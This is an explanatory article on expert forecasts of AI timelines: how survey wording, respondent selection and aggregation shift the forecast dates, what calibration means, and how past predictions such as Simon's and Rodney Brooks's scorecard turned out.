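# Expert forecasts of AI timelines and how far to trust confident predictions outside a researcher's own field

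## What an AI timeline forecast says and who makes one

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of how likely a defined AI capability is to exist by given dates. The most common subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or beats skilled humans across most cognitive work. AGI has no agreed definition, so surveys and forecasters each use their own, and a forecast date means little without the definition behind it. Governments use such forecasts to judge how urgently to regulate, companies to justify investment, and individuals to plan careers.

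### A probability for every date

A complete forecast spreads probability over many years. Forecasters usually summarize it with a few numbers. The median is the year by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The mode is the single most likely year. An 80% interval runs from the year by which they give the event a 10% chance to the year by which they give it a 90% chance. For AI, most of these distributions rise steeply over the next few years and then trail off for decades, so the mode is earlier than the median.

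In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for expecting AGI early. Kokotajlo's forecast at the time was for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. He gave a 28% chance to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to everything later. A minister who heard only "2030" would probably plan for something between 2029 and 2031, a much narrower range than Kokotajlo's forecast.

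Forecasts have already been misread this way. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Before they added it, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus had already treated the year as a prediction they had withdrawn, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. His reading is understandable, since the scenario has a year for a title. But a person who gives an event a 27% chance by 2028 expects it not to happen by then, and its absence in 2028 would count only mildly against them.

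### The forecasts in force in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Superforecasters are people whom researchers selected for top accuracy in scored forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-term geopolitical questions. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published the newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a survey of machine-learning researchers at large by the research group AI Impacts. The forecasting website Metaculus pools estimates that anyone can submit, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives its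 figures.

| Who forecast, and when | What has to exist | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers that a company would prefer, on their own, to the best human team without AI | Likely during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development much | Lifland and colleagues |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | AGI on a four-part definition that includes robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
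| Toby Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 50% by 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away | Forethought |
| Machine-learning researchers, December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 | Portfolio |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI that most LEAP panelists agree exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |
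| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | Forecasting Research Institute |

The LEAP dates need the most care because they are conditional. The institute asked for the chance that more than half the panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and then for the year in which they would do so if they ever did. The experts' median answers were 80% and 2050. A forecaster whose answers match the experts' medians on both questions would give AGI a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance (half of 80%) by 2050, and would reach an even chance only sometime between 2050 and 2065.

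To count, the system must also be on sale, not just working in a laboratory. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must beat a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. It must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The AI Futures Project, at the other end of the table, used to publish forecasts that were ambiguous about whether they allowed for government intervention. Since an update in August 2026, it has forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who agrees with the group about the technology but expects a serious pause would therefore expect later dates than it publishes.

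Its dates also change quickly. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August the group reported little change. By November, Eli Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher, the first row of the table, had moved from about 2030 to 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes that figure in *Quickly, There's No Time*, and also the group's 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz, a blogger who also thinks the danger is near, puts the chance of reaching the researcher milestone in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

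They moved mostly because of a single report. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to (the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can check only part of this. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the published version leaves out some of the findings that most shaped METR's conclusions about risk, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

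The technology writer Ramez Naam draws nearly the opposite lesson from other data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark trends with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. It finds that the systems handle much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, and that the length of task OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the short-timeline forecasts imply. Naam uses hardly any Anthropic data because Anthropic has not released enough detail. The two sides are therefore largely looking at different companies, and both could be right about the ones they studied.

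The Metaculus figure predates all of this. As 80,000 Hours points out, its definition is too strict in requiring robotic skills, which lag behind, and too loose in not testing whether a system can work independently over long stretches or come up with new scientific ideas. A system could meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote office jobs.

The earliest dates show most clearly how much the definition matters. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of the 103 AI researchers polled by the news outlet Cybernews in October 2026 think AGI already exists. They defined it as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. The percentage is uncertain because the sample is small. Still, some specialists think a more loosely defined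 version of the event that LEAP's median expert dates to 2050 has already happened.

Leaders of AI laboratories give the earliest dates and the vaguest definitions. When *AI 2027* came out, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. In early 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further and said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said that a comparable level would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all. Its author thought the prediction unlikely to come true, but had to work out a testable version before assessing it.

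### Who makes the forecasts

Machine-learning researchers know how the methods work and where they fail. But most specialize in one kind of algorithm, and 80,000 Hours argues that publishing papers on it does not make someone good at judging trends across the whole field. Researchers have less of a financial stake in an early date than company founders do. According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts sample consisted of 1,580 researchers who had published in leading journals and conferences. It probably included too few people from the frontier companies, because those companies publish less and less there.

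Laboratory staff can see unreleased models that nobody else can, but they also have the plainest reasons to exaggerate. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to join these companies, and leaders have to raise enormous sums. Marcus makes the accusation directly, calling *AI 2027* practically marketing material for OpenAI and Anthropic. However, a motive to exaggerate does not show how large the error is. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that the company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, while most others had predicted slower progress than occurred.

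Economists know how earlier technologies spread through firms and affected wages and output, and policy researchers know how legislatures, agencies and armed forces behave. Neither kind of training helps much in predicting what the next model will be able to do. The incentives of both groups are harder to determine. An economist's standing depends on estimates that colleagues can defend from past data, which probably favours modest numbers, while a think tank gains grants and attention when its subject looks urgent.

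The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists the 277 experts who answered LEAP's second wave: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. More than half were economists or policy researchers. If the later waves had a similar mix, the experts' forecast of 2050 does not come mainly from people who build AI. That might not matter much, because the institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which covers the first three waves, reports no systematic differences between the professions.

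Superforecasters have a proven habit of giving careful probabilities, and tournaments reward them only for accuracy. But tournaments end long before anyone can score a forecast about 2047, and many superforecasters know little about AI. Their forecasts also differ widely. In 2022, a group of 33 put the chance of AGI by the late 2040s at only 25%. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of superforecasters that had studied AI much more closely, gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, and Samotsvety's members were more likely to be interested in AI already, so it is hard to say how much of the gap came from knowing more. Metaculus has a similar selection problem because its forecasters choose their own questions.

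The last group builds models of AI progress full time. Kokotajlo's simplest calculation from August is an example. He estimated that AI was making software engineers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain (the part above normal speed) doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to engineers working about twenty times as fast. The gain would therefore have to grow from one to nineteen times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028.

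Every input to that calculation is partly a judgement. Kokotajlo regarded a speed-up of 1.04 times as roughly a lower bound for the present. With that starting figure and no other changes, the calculation gives 2030. Some of the evidence came from surveys of Anthropic employees, whom the group suspects of overestimating. These modellers know the data better than almost anyone, but their reputations are tied to a published scenario, and the AI Futures Project concedes that its members may have unconsciously picked parameters that confirmed their existing beliefs.

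### Three kinds of question

People who argue about timelines are often arguing about different events. Some forecasts are about what AI systems will be able to do. For example, LEAP asked when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. Other forecasts are about how many firms will use AI for such tasks, and for how much of the work. A system can be capable for years before most organisations trust it, can afford it or have reorganised around it.

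Some forecasts are about how economies and governments will respond to AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP panelists forecast when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers lifespans, wealth and happiness. These outcomes depend on voters, courts, central banks and hospitals at least as much as on software.

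A single claim often combines all three. *AI 2027* opens with the prediction that "the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will be enormous", greater than that of the Industrial Revolution. For that to come true, superhuman AI has to exist well before the decade ends, and businesses and states have to use it on a large scale within the same ten years. The effects also have to exceed those of the Industrial Revolution, which will not happen if, for example, governments ration the technology or a physical bottleneck holds back growth.

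A prediction that AI will cause an upheaval by a given date depends on several things happening, so it can be unlikely even when each step is fairly likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives the capability an 80% chance of arriving in time, wide use a 60% chance if it does, and the upheaval a 50% chance if both happen. The whole prediction then has a 24% chance of being right. A person can therefore have good reason to be confident about the capability but not about the whole prediction. Ord's definition of transformative AI also partly combines capability with its effects, since it requires both a dangerous level of capability and an actual doubling in the rate of progress.

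### What it means to be calibrated

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain. If it rains on only half of those days, she is overconfident. Similarly, someone who gives many 80% intervals for dates should see about one in five outcomes fall outside them. If none do, the intervals were too wide.

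We can therefore learn very little about a forecaster from one outcome. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain is not wrong just because it rains. AGI, however defined, will arrive for the first time only once, so nobody can judge a person's calibration from that event alone. The evidence has to come from their other forecasts, ideally many of them on related questions with known outcomes.

Forecasters have less room for error as their stated probabilities approach 0 or 1. Amodei has said "almost certainly" by 2030, while Marcus, a sceptic, said in November 2025 that AGI is not coming in Donald Trump's second term "and never was". Neither gave a probability. If each meant something like 97%, about three in a hundred statements made with that much confidence should turn out false. A forecaster on either side who is wrong ten times in a hundred at that level is overconfident.

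A calibrated forecast can also be uninformative. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning will be perfectly calibrated but won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

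## How question wording and the choice of respondents change the forecast date

A forecast date such as 2042 depends on whom a survey team invites, who replies, how the team defines the milestone, whether it asks for a year or a probability, and how it merges hundreds of answers into one curve. Where researchers have measured the effects, changing the respondents or the form of the question tends to move the date by roughly ten or fifteen years, while changing the definition or the method of merging can move it by forty years or more.

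AI Impacts has surveyed people who have published machine-learning papers four times with very similar questions, so the surveys are the best place to see several of these effects. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, and Portfolio gives its dates.

| Survey taken | Researchers analysed | Response rate | Machines can do every task: 50% by | Machines can do every occupation: 50% by |
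|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | About 100 years away |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 (published September 2026) | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 19 years earlier over the survey series, with most of the shift between 2022 and 2023. Wording doesn't explain that shift, because the questions in those two rounds were nearly identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The release of ChatGPT between the two rounds is a likelier reason. The trend within the series is therefore more informative than any single date in it. Even the researchers' newest answers predate all the models of 2025 and 2026.

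### Who is invited and who replies

In the early 2010s, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and 170 people answered. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a reissue of their paper, gives the median year for an even chance as 2040 among people who had attended conferences on AGI and 2050 among the hundred most cited authors in AI.

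*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents came from the list of most cited authors, and that one might expect people who work on general intelligence to think it is near. A survey of the AGI conferences alone would have produced a date ten years earlier than a survey of the most cited authors. The groups hardly differed about the near future, though, with medians of 2022 and 2024 for a 10% chance.

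AI Impacts avoids this problem by inviting everyone who published in selected venues. For the latest round, it used six leading conferences and journals from 2023 and emailed 19,874 addresses. It received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 were left after it removed people it had invited by mistake. But about nine in ten of those invited did not answer, and their views could differ from those of the people who did.

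In 2023 the team compared response rates across groups of researchers and found that most were similar. This makes bias less likely on traits the team could look up, but it doesn't show what the majority who didn't respond think about AI. Commenters on the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* disagreed about how much the low response rate matters. One argued that a 15% response rate did not seriously undermine the main conclusions. The discussion also raised the possibility that academics and junior employees reply more often. AI Impacts' *FAQ* attributes much of the distrust to misunderstandings of the method.

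More worryingly, people may decide whether to reply based on their views. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, argues that a separate question in the survey, on the probability of human extinction, inherently promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. If researchers who agree with him don't finish the questionnaire, those who do will more often be people who take powerful AI seriously, and their forecasts will probably be earlier, though nobody has measured by how many years.

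In a sample as small as 49 people, a few changed answers can move the forecast date by more than a decade. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes 49 researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019. Their pooled date for machines that can do every task seemed to move from 2062 to 2076, so they may have become more sceptical during three years of rapid progress, or a few of them may have changed their answers enough to move the result. The well-known 13-year drop between 2022 and 2023 is slightly smaller, but it is based on hundreds of answers in the first year and thousands in the second.

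### Every task or every occupation

In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date changes most when the question switches between two similar-sounding definitions. AI Impacts asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asked others about "full automation of labor", which applies the same standard to every occupation. The pooled answers in 2023 gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

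These dates are in the wrong order. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also be able to do every job. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but its forecast date was 69 years later. The gap was 104 years in 2022 and 56 years in the latest survey, so it is shrinking but still large. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But both groups came from the same pool of researchers, so the choice of respondents can't easily explain the gap.

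The gap is also much smaller at the early end. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, gives a 10% chance of machines that can do every task by 2027 and a 10% chance of machines that can do every occupation by 2037. The two groups were therefore ten years apart on when AI might first be able to do all this work, compared with almost seventy years on when it probably would.

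According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the wording matters so much, though they suspect that the differing definitions and phrasing account for part of it. One plausible explanation is that "every occupation" makes people think of particular jobs, such as nursing or judging, and of whichever seems hardest to automate. "Every task" is more abstract and may bring to mind the sort of test that AI systems keep passing.

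Another explanation is that respondents misread the question. AI Impacts wanted to know when machines could do the jobs, whether or not anyone would let them, but respondents could easily read "full automation of labor" as a prediction that employers will replace their staff. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) read it in roughly this way in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, and say that the milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. (Language models drafted most of the review, and RAND's researchers checked and revised it.) If professional analysts can take the question that way, some respondents probably did too.

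Most of the researchers had probably never settled on a date, and each wording of the question produced a different guess, so I would not treat either date as their real opinion. The headline "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" is accurate for only one wording, since the other gives 2116.

Definitions also include conditions that headlines often omit. The 2023 dates are conditional on science continuing without major disruption. Without that condition, a respondent who expects a war, a ban or some other catastrophe to interrupt research should give a later date or a lower chance of arrival.

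### Asking for a year or for a probability

Using the same definition, a survey team can ask in what year the chance will reach 50%, or name a year and ask how likely the event is by then. A person with a clear forecast in mind would give consistent answers to both questions. AI Impacts uses both forms with different respondents, and people asked for probabilities for set years tend to imply later dates. Sarma and colleagues report that framing effects within a single definition can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years.

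Question wording could change the forecast date if people form their forecasts while answering. "In what year will the chance reach 50%?" suggests that it eventually will, so the respondent only has to decide when. "How likely is it within ten years?" lets doubters give a small number without thinking about the distant future. Müller and Bostrom partly dealt with this by adding a "never" box next to a list of years that ran to 5000.

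The answer options can distort a forecast even more than the wording of the question. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* criticises a survey on superintelligence by the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, which offered four choices: within 10 years, in 10 to 25 years, in more than 25 years, or never. Someone who expected superintelligence in 30 years had to choose the same answer as someone who expected it in 300. If most respondents choose that answer, a median date can't be calculated.

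Estimates of very small probabilities are the most sensitive to question wording. In a 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how likely humanity is to go extinct by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other rare events, such as being struck by lightning. That is a 750,000-fold difference. One of the institute's researchers has since described this as a problem with measuring low probabilities, separate from the effects of wording in general. That distinction is fair, and it would be wrong to expect as large an effect on a median date. But timeline forecasts also include low probabilities, such as the chance of AGI by the end of next year, and if a survey collects these in percentages, the answers may reflect little more than respondents' habit of saying "5%".

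### How many answers become one date

Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance, but the mean of their dates was 2081, 41 years later. The mean was later because some people chose years that were centuries away, and nobody could offset those answers by choosing a year far in the past. The median is the better summary here because one extreme answer, such as the year 5000, cannot move it much.

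The AI Impacts forecasts are harder to analyse because each person gives three points on a curve (for example, the years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance). Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, separates the analysis into two steps, both of which require judgement. An analyst first fits a full curve through each person's three points, which means guessing what the person believes about all the other years, and then combines the curves.

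AI Impacts combined respondents' forecasts by averaging their probabilities for each year. A few people who are confident that a milestone is near can raise the average a lot. For example, if three respondents put the chance of a milestone by 2048 at 1%, 5% and 60%, the average is 22%, but the median is only 5%.

Adamczewski's preferred summary of the 2023 data takes the median respondent and gives equal weight to the questions about tasks and occupations. It puts the chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. The better-known summary of the same survey is a 50% chance by 2047. Both accurately describe the researchers' answers, but they would give a politician very different impressions of when to expect such machines.

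Adamczewski's analysis also shows that the researchers disagree widely, which neither headline date reflects. For 2048, the middle half of their probabilities ranged from 1% to 60%.

### LEAP's panel and its scenario question

The Forecasting Research Institute designed LEAP to avoid some of these weaknesses. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts and the general public, which the institute plans to continue through 2028. Because the surveys return to the same panel, a change in the forecasts is less likely to come from a change in who replied. Most questions are about events that can be checked later. The panelists also explain their reasoning, and they wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves.

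The full panel of about 340 experts has a similar mix of professions to the second wave. Just over half of the computer scientists were professors, mostly at top-ranked universities. Twenty industry members, about 6% of the experts, worked for the leading companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute asks the same questions of 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, and weights the public's answers to match the US population.

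The institute's finding that the professions do not differ systematically rests on 408 comparisons. Only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Individual experts disagree widely. The most optimistic quarter gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI will substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less. Replacing ten doubters with ten enthusiasts from the same profession could therefore change LEAP's medians noticeably, while a different mix of economists and computer scientists would probably change them very little.

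Experts and the public differ more. On the Forecasting Research Institute's question about eight-hour software tasks, the public's median forecast was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. But all three groups expected almost the same task length, between 3 and 3.5 hours, by the end of 2026. As in Müller and Bostrom's survey, the choice of respondents had little effect on near-term forecasts but shifted longer-term ones by several years.

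LEAP's first wave contained a serious mistake despite its careful design. The institute described the world at the end of 2030 under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. In November 2025 the institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

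But the institute had asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. Critics, including the blogger titotal, pointed out that this is a question about a vote share. When an election forecaster predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning might be close to 100%, not 55%.

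Two imaginary panelists show what went wrong. Anna thinks there is a 23% chance that AI will transform the world so obviously that every panelist chooses "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody will, so on average she expects 23% of the votes to go to "rapid". Boris is sure that 2030 will be a confusing year in which 23% of the panel calls progress rapid and everyone else disagrees. Both can answer 23%, but only Anna gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If she had read the question as asking for the single most likely vote share, she would have answered zero.

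Vote shares therefore equal probabilities only if panelists expect their colleagues to agree almost completely in 2030 and report the average of the outcomes they can imagine. The published figures don't show how many did either. The wording mistake mattered more than most because the rapid scenario is close to what many people mean by AGI, so readers of the original announcement could reasonably have taken it as a forecast of a 23% chance of something like AGI by 2030.

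The critics also objected that even the "slow" scenario required a lot of progress. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take a person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some modern homes. Respondents who expected less had no lower option. One critic noted that Metaculus forecasters, who are not known for conservative AI forecasts, did not expect such robots until mid-2032. A report co-author replied that respondents could also choose the slow scenario as the "best match" for even slower progress, and that some people thought AI had already reached it. Both the objection and the reply can be true, but only if respondents interpreted the same description very differently.

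The institute handled the criticism well. It first agreed to describe the scenarios only as the best match for reality, while one author continued to defend calling the results probabilities. By early December 2025 the institute had dropped that description too, and had changed both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The number is the same, but it is no longer presented as the probability of rapid progress.

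The later question, which produced the 2050 median for AGI, was better because it asked for the probability of a majority verdict. With that wording, Anna and Boris could no longer give the same answer but mean different things.

### Scoring people by their colleagues' answers

The institute asked about votes because no official statistic will record whether progress by 2030 was "rapid", and forecasters tend to take more care when they expect to be scored. If the panel votes at the end of 2030, the institute can compare each prediction with the vote. For questions that nobody can settle for decades, researchers sometimes score people immediately on how well they predict their colleagues' current answers. They hope that people who understand a subject will also know what other informed people think about it, and that the crowd's answer will be a decent substitute for the truth.

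*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people about "digital minds", defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for wellbeing at least roughly as great as a typical human's. Participants estimated the chance that such minds will exist by 2040. They also predicted the median answer of their own expert group, and part of their payment depended on how accurate they were.

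| Group | Participants | Average prediction of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital-minds researchers | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| Philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI research and policy experts overestimated how doubtful their colleagues were by 18 percentage points. That is a large error, and it is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01), even with only 18 people. The forecasters erred by nearly as much in the other direction. The four people who claimed no expertise predicted their own group almost perfectly, but with so few people that may have been luck.

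Caviola and Saad offer several explanations. The AI experts may have believed that they knew something their colleagues didn't. They may have kept quiet about early dates for professional reasons, so that everyone underestimated how common such views were. Or the survey may have attracted people with unusually early dates, in which case the experts could have been right about their profession and wrong only about who took the survey. If so, scoring forecasts this way would penalize people for knowing their field well.

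It is not clear how much self-selection affected the dates. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible. The sample's median date for a 50% chance of digital minds was 2050. They cite a larger, more representative survey in which AI researchers estimated when AI systems will have subjective experience, and its median was also 2050. The definitions differ a little, so the match could be a coincidence.

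Predicting colleagues' answers perfectly would not show that someone can predict AI. If a whole profession's forecasts are twenty years too late, the member who knows the profession best will score highest, and someone with a more accurate forecast may score low. Payment can make this worse, because people who expect to earn more by matching their group have a reason to move their stated answers toward what they think the group believes. For the AI experts in this survey, that would have meant moving from 50% toward 32%, a figure that did not describe their group.

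## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

Comparing old forecasts with what happened is a better test of whether people can predict AI progress than asking them what their colleagues think. For AGI, the comparison is lopsided because the only forecast dates that have passed came from people who expected it early. Forecasts about narrower matters, such as test scores, robot taxis and company revenue, can be wrong in either direction, and researchers have now checked dozens of them.

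### Sixty years of early dates

In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and later a Nobel laureate in economics, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. More than forty years after his 1985 deadline, machines still cannot nurse a patient or rewire a house. In 1958 he and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did beat the reigning champion in 1997, but it took about four times as long as they expected.

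*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined whether such forecasts were typical, using a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint of a range or the median answer of a survey.

The predicted dates varied widely, commonly by fifty years, and seven were later than 2100. But many forecasters put human-level AI a similar number of years ahead. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years away, as Simon had. So did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. One explanation is that a date about twenty years away is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem relevant, but too far away to embarrass them during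 their current career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested and rejected the joke that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake, however. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces the error to a spreadsheet column that the pair seem to have misread. The column recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction, and "expert authority" meant that the prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgement. An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts could be counted as an expert. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and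 Sotala agree that they made the error.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by profession. Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. Half of the predictions from everyone else were for more than 75 years ahead, compared with 8% of those from AGI researchers. The samples are tiny, but people who had chosen to work on general intelligence seem to have expected it soonest.

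The failed predictions are weaker evidence than they seem. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so only predictions of earlier dates could have been proven wrong by then. Bold predictions are also easier to find decades later than cautious ones. Donald Michie's survey of computer scientists in the early 1970s counts as a single prediction in the database, but it covered many more people than the surviving public predictions from before 1980. Most of them apparently did not expect human-level AI by 2014, so Simon's prediction, which was far too early, may not have been typical of his colleagues.

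AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that past predictions differing by a century cannot mostly be right, although the distribution as a whole might still be informative. It also finds that, apart from the very oldest, earlier and later predictions look alike, which is weak evidence that forecasters were not learning much from events.

In AI Impacts' surveys, researchers estimated in 2016 that machines able to do every task were 45 years away. In December 2024, they estimated about 18 years. The estimate fell by 27 years in about eight years, so researchers were clearly responding to something. However, 18 years is within the same range that many failed forecasts gave.

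Some recent forecasters have repeated Simon's mistake over much shorter periods. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several predictions for that year. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human, which the list rates as mostly false. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet six figures that his company would have AGI, defined as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem. Both Taelin and McLau were wrong, but we can learn less from McLau's error because he left a 40% chance that none would.

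### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has worked in AI since 1976, published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to score them every year until 2050. He labelled most of them "no earlier than" a certain year, others "by" a certain year, and a few "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050.

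In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his 2018 predictions had held up pretty well but had been a little too optimistic overall. He found this ironic because he thinks many readers considered them very pessimistic at the time.

Brooks published the latest scoring in August 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He settled seven more predictions before their dates because he thought the outcomes were already clear, which leaves 19 open. For example, he had said that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo, the market leader, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. He had also said that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was below 8.5%. A third prediction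 was that before 2028 no robot would be able to do several jobs like helping an elderly person out of bed, and none has yet shown that it can reliably do even that one.

Brooks was right about these, but "no earlier than" predictions are relatively easy to get right. "Not before 2028" comes true if the event happens in 2029, in 2090 or never, so someone who said it about every new technology would look wise whenever one disappointed. The "by" predictions are riskier, and some have gone badly. Brooks expected tourists to be taking suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026, but one of the two companies in the business has paused its flights for two years and the other is still building new vehicles. He also says his prediction that a major city would ban human-driven cars from a sizeable area by 2031 is in grave danger.

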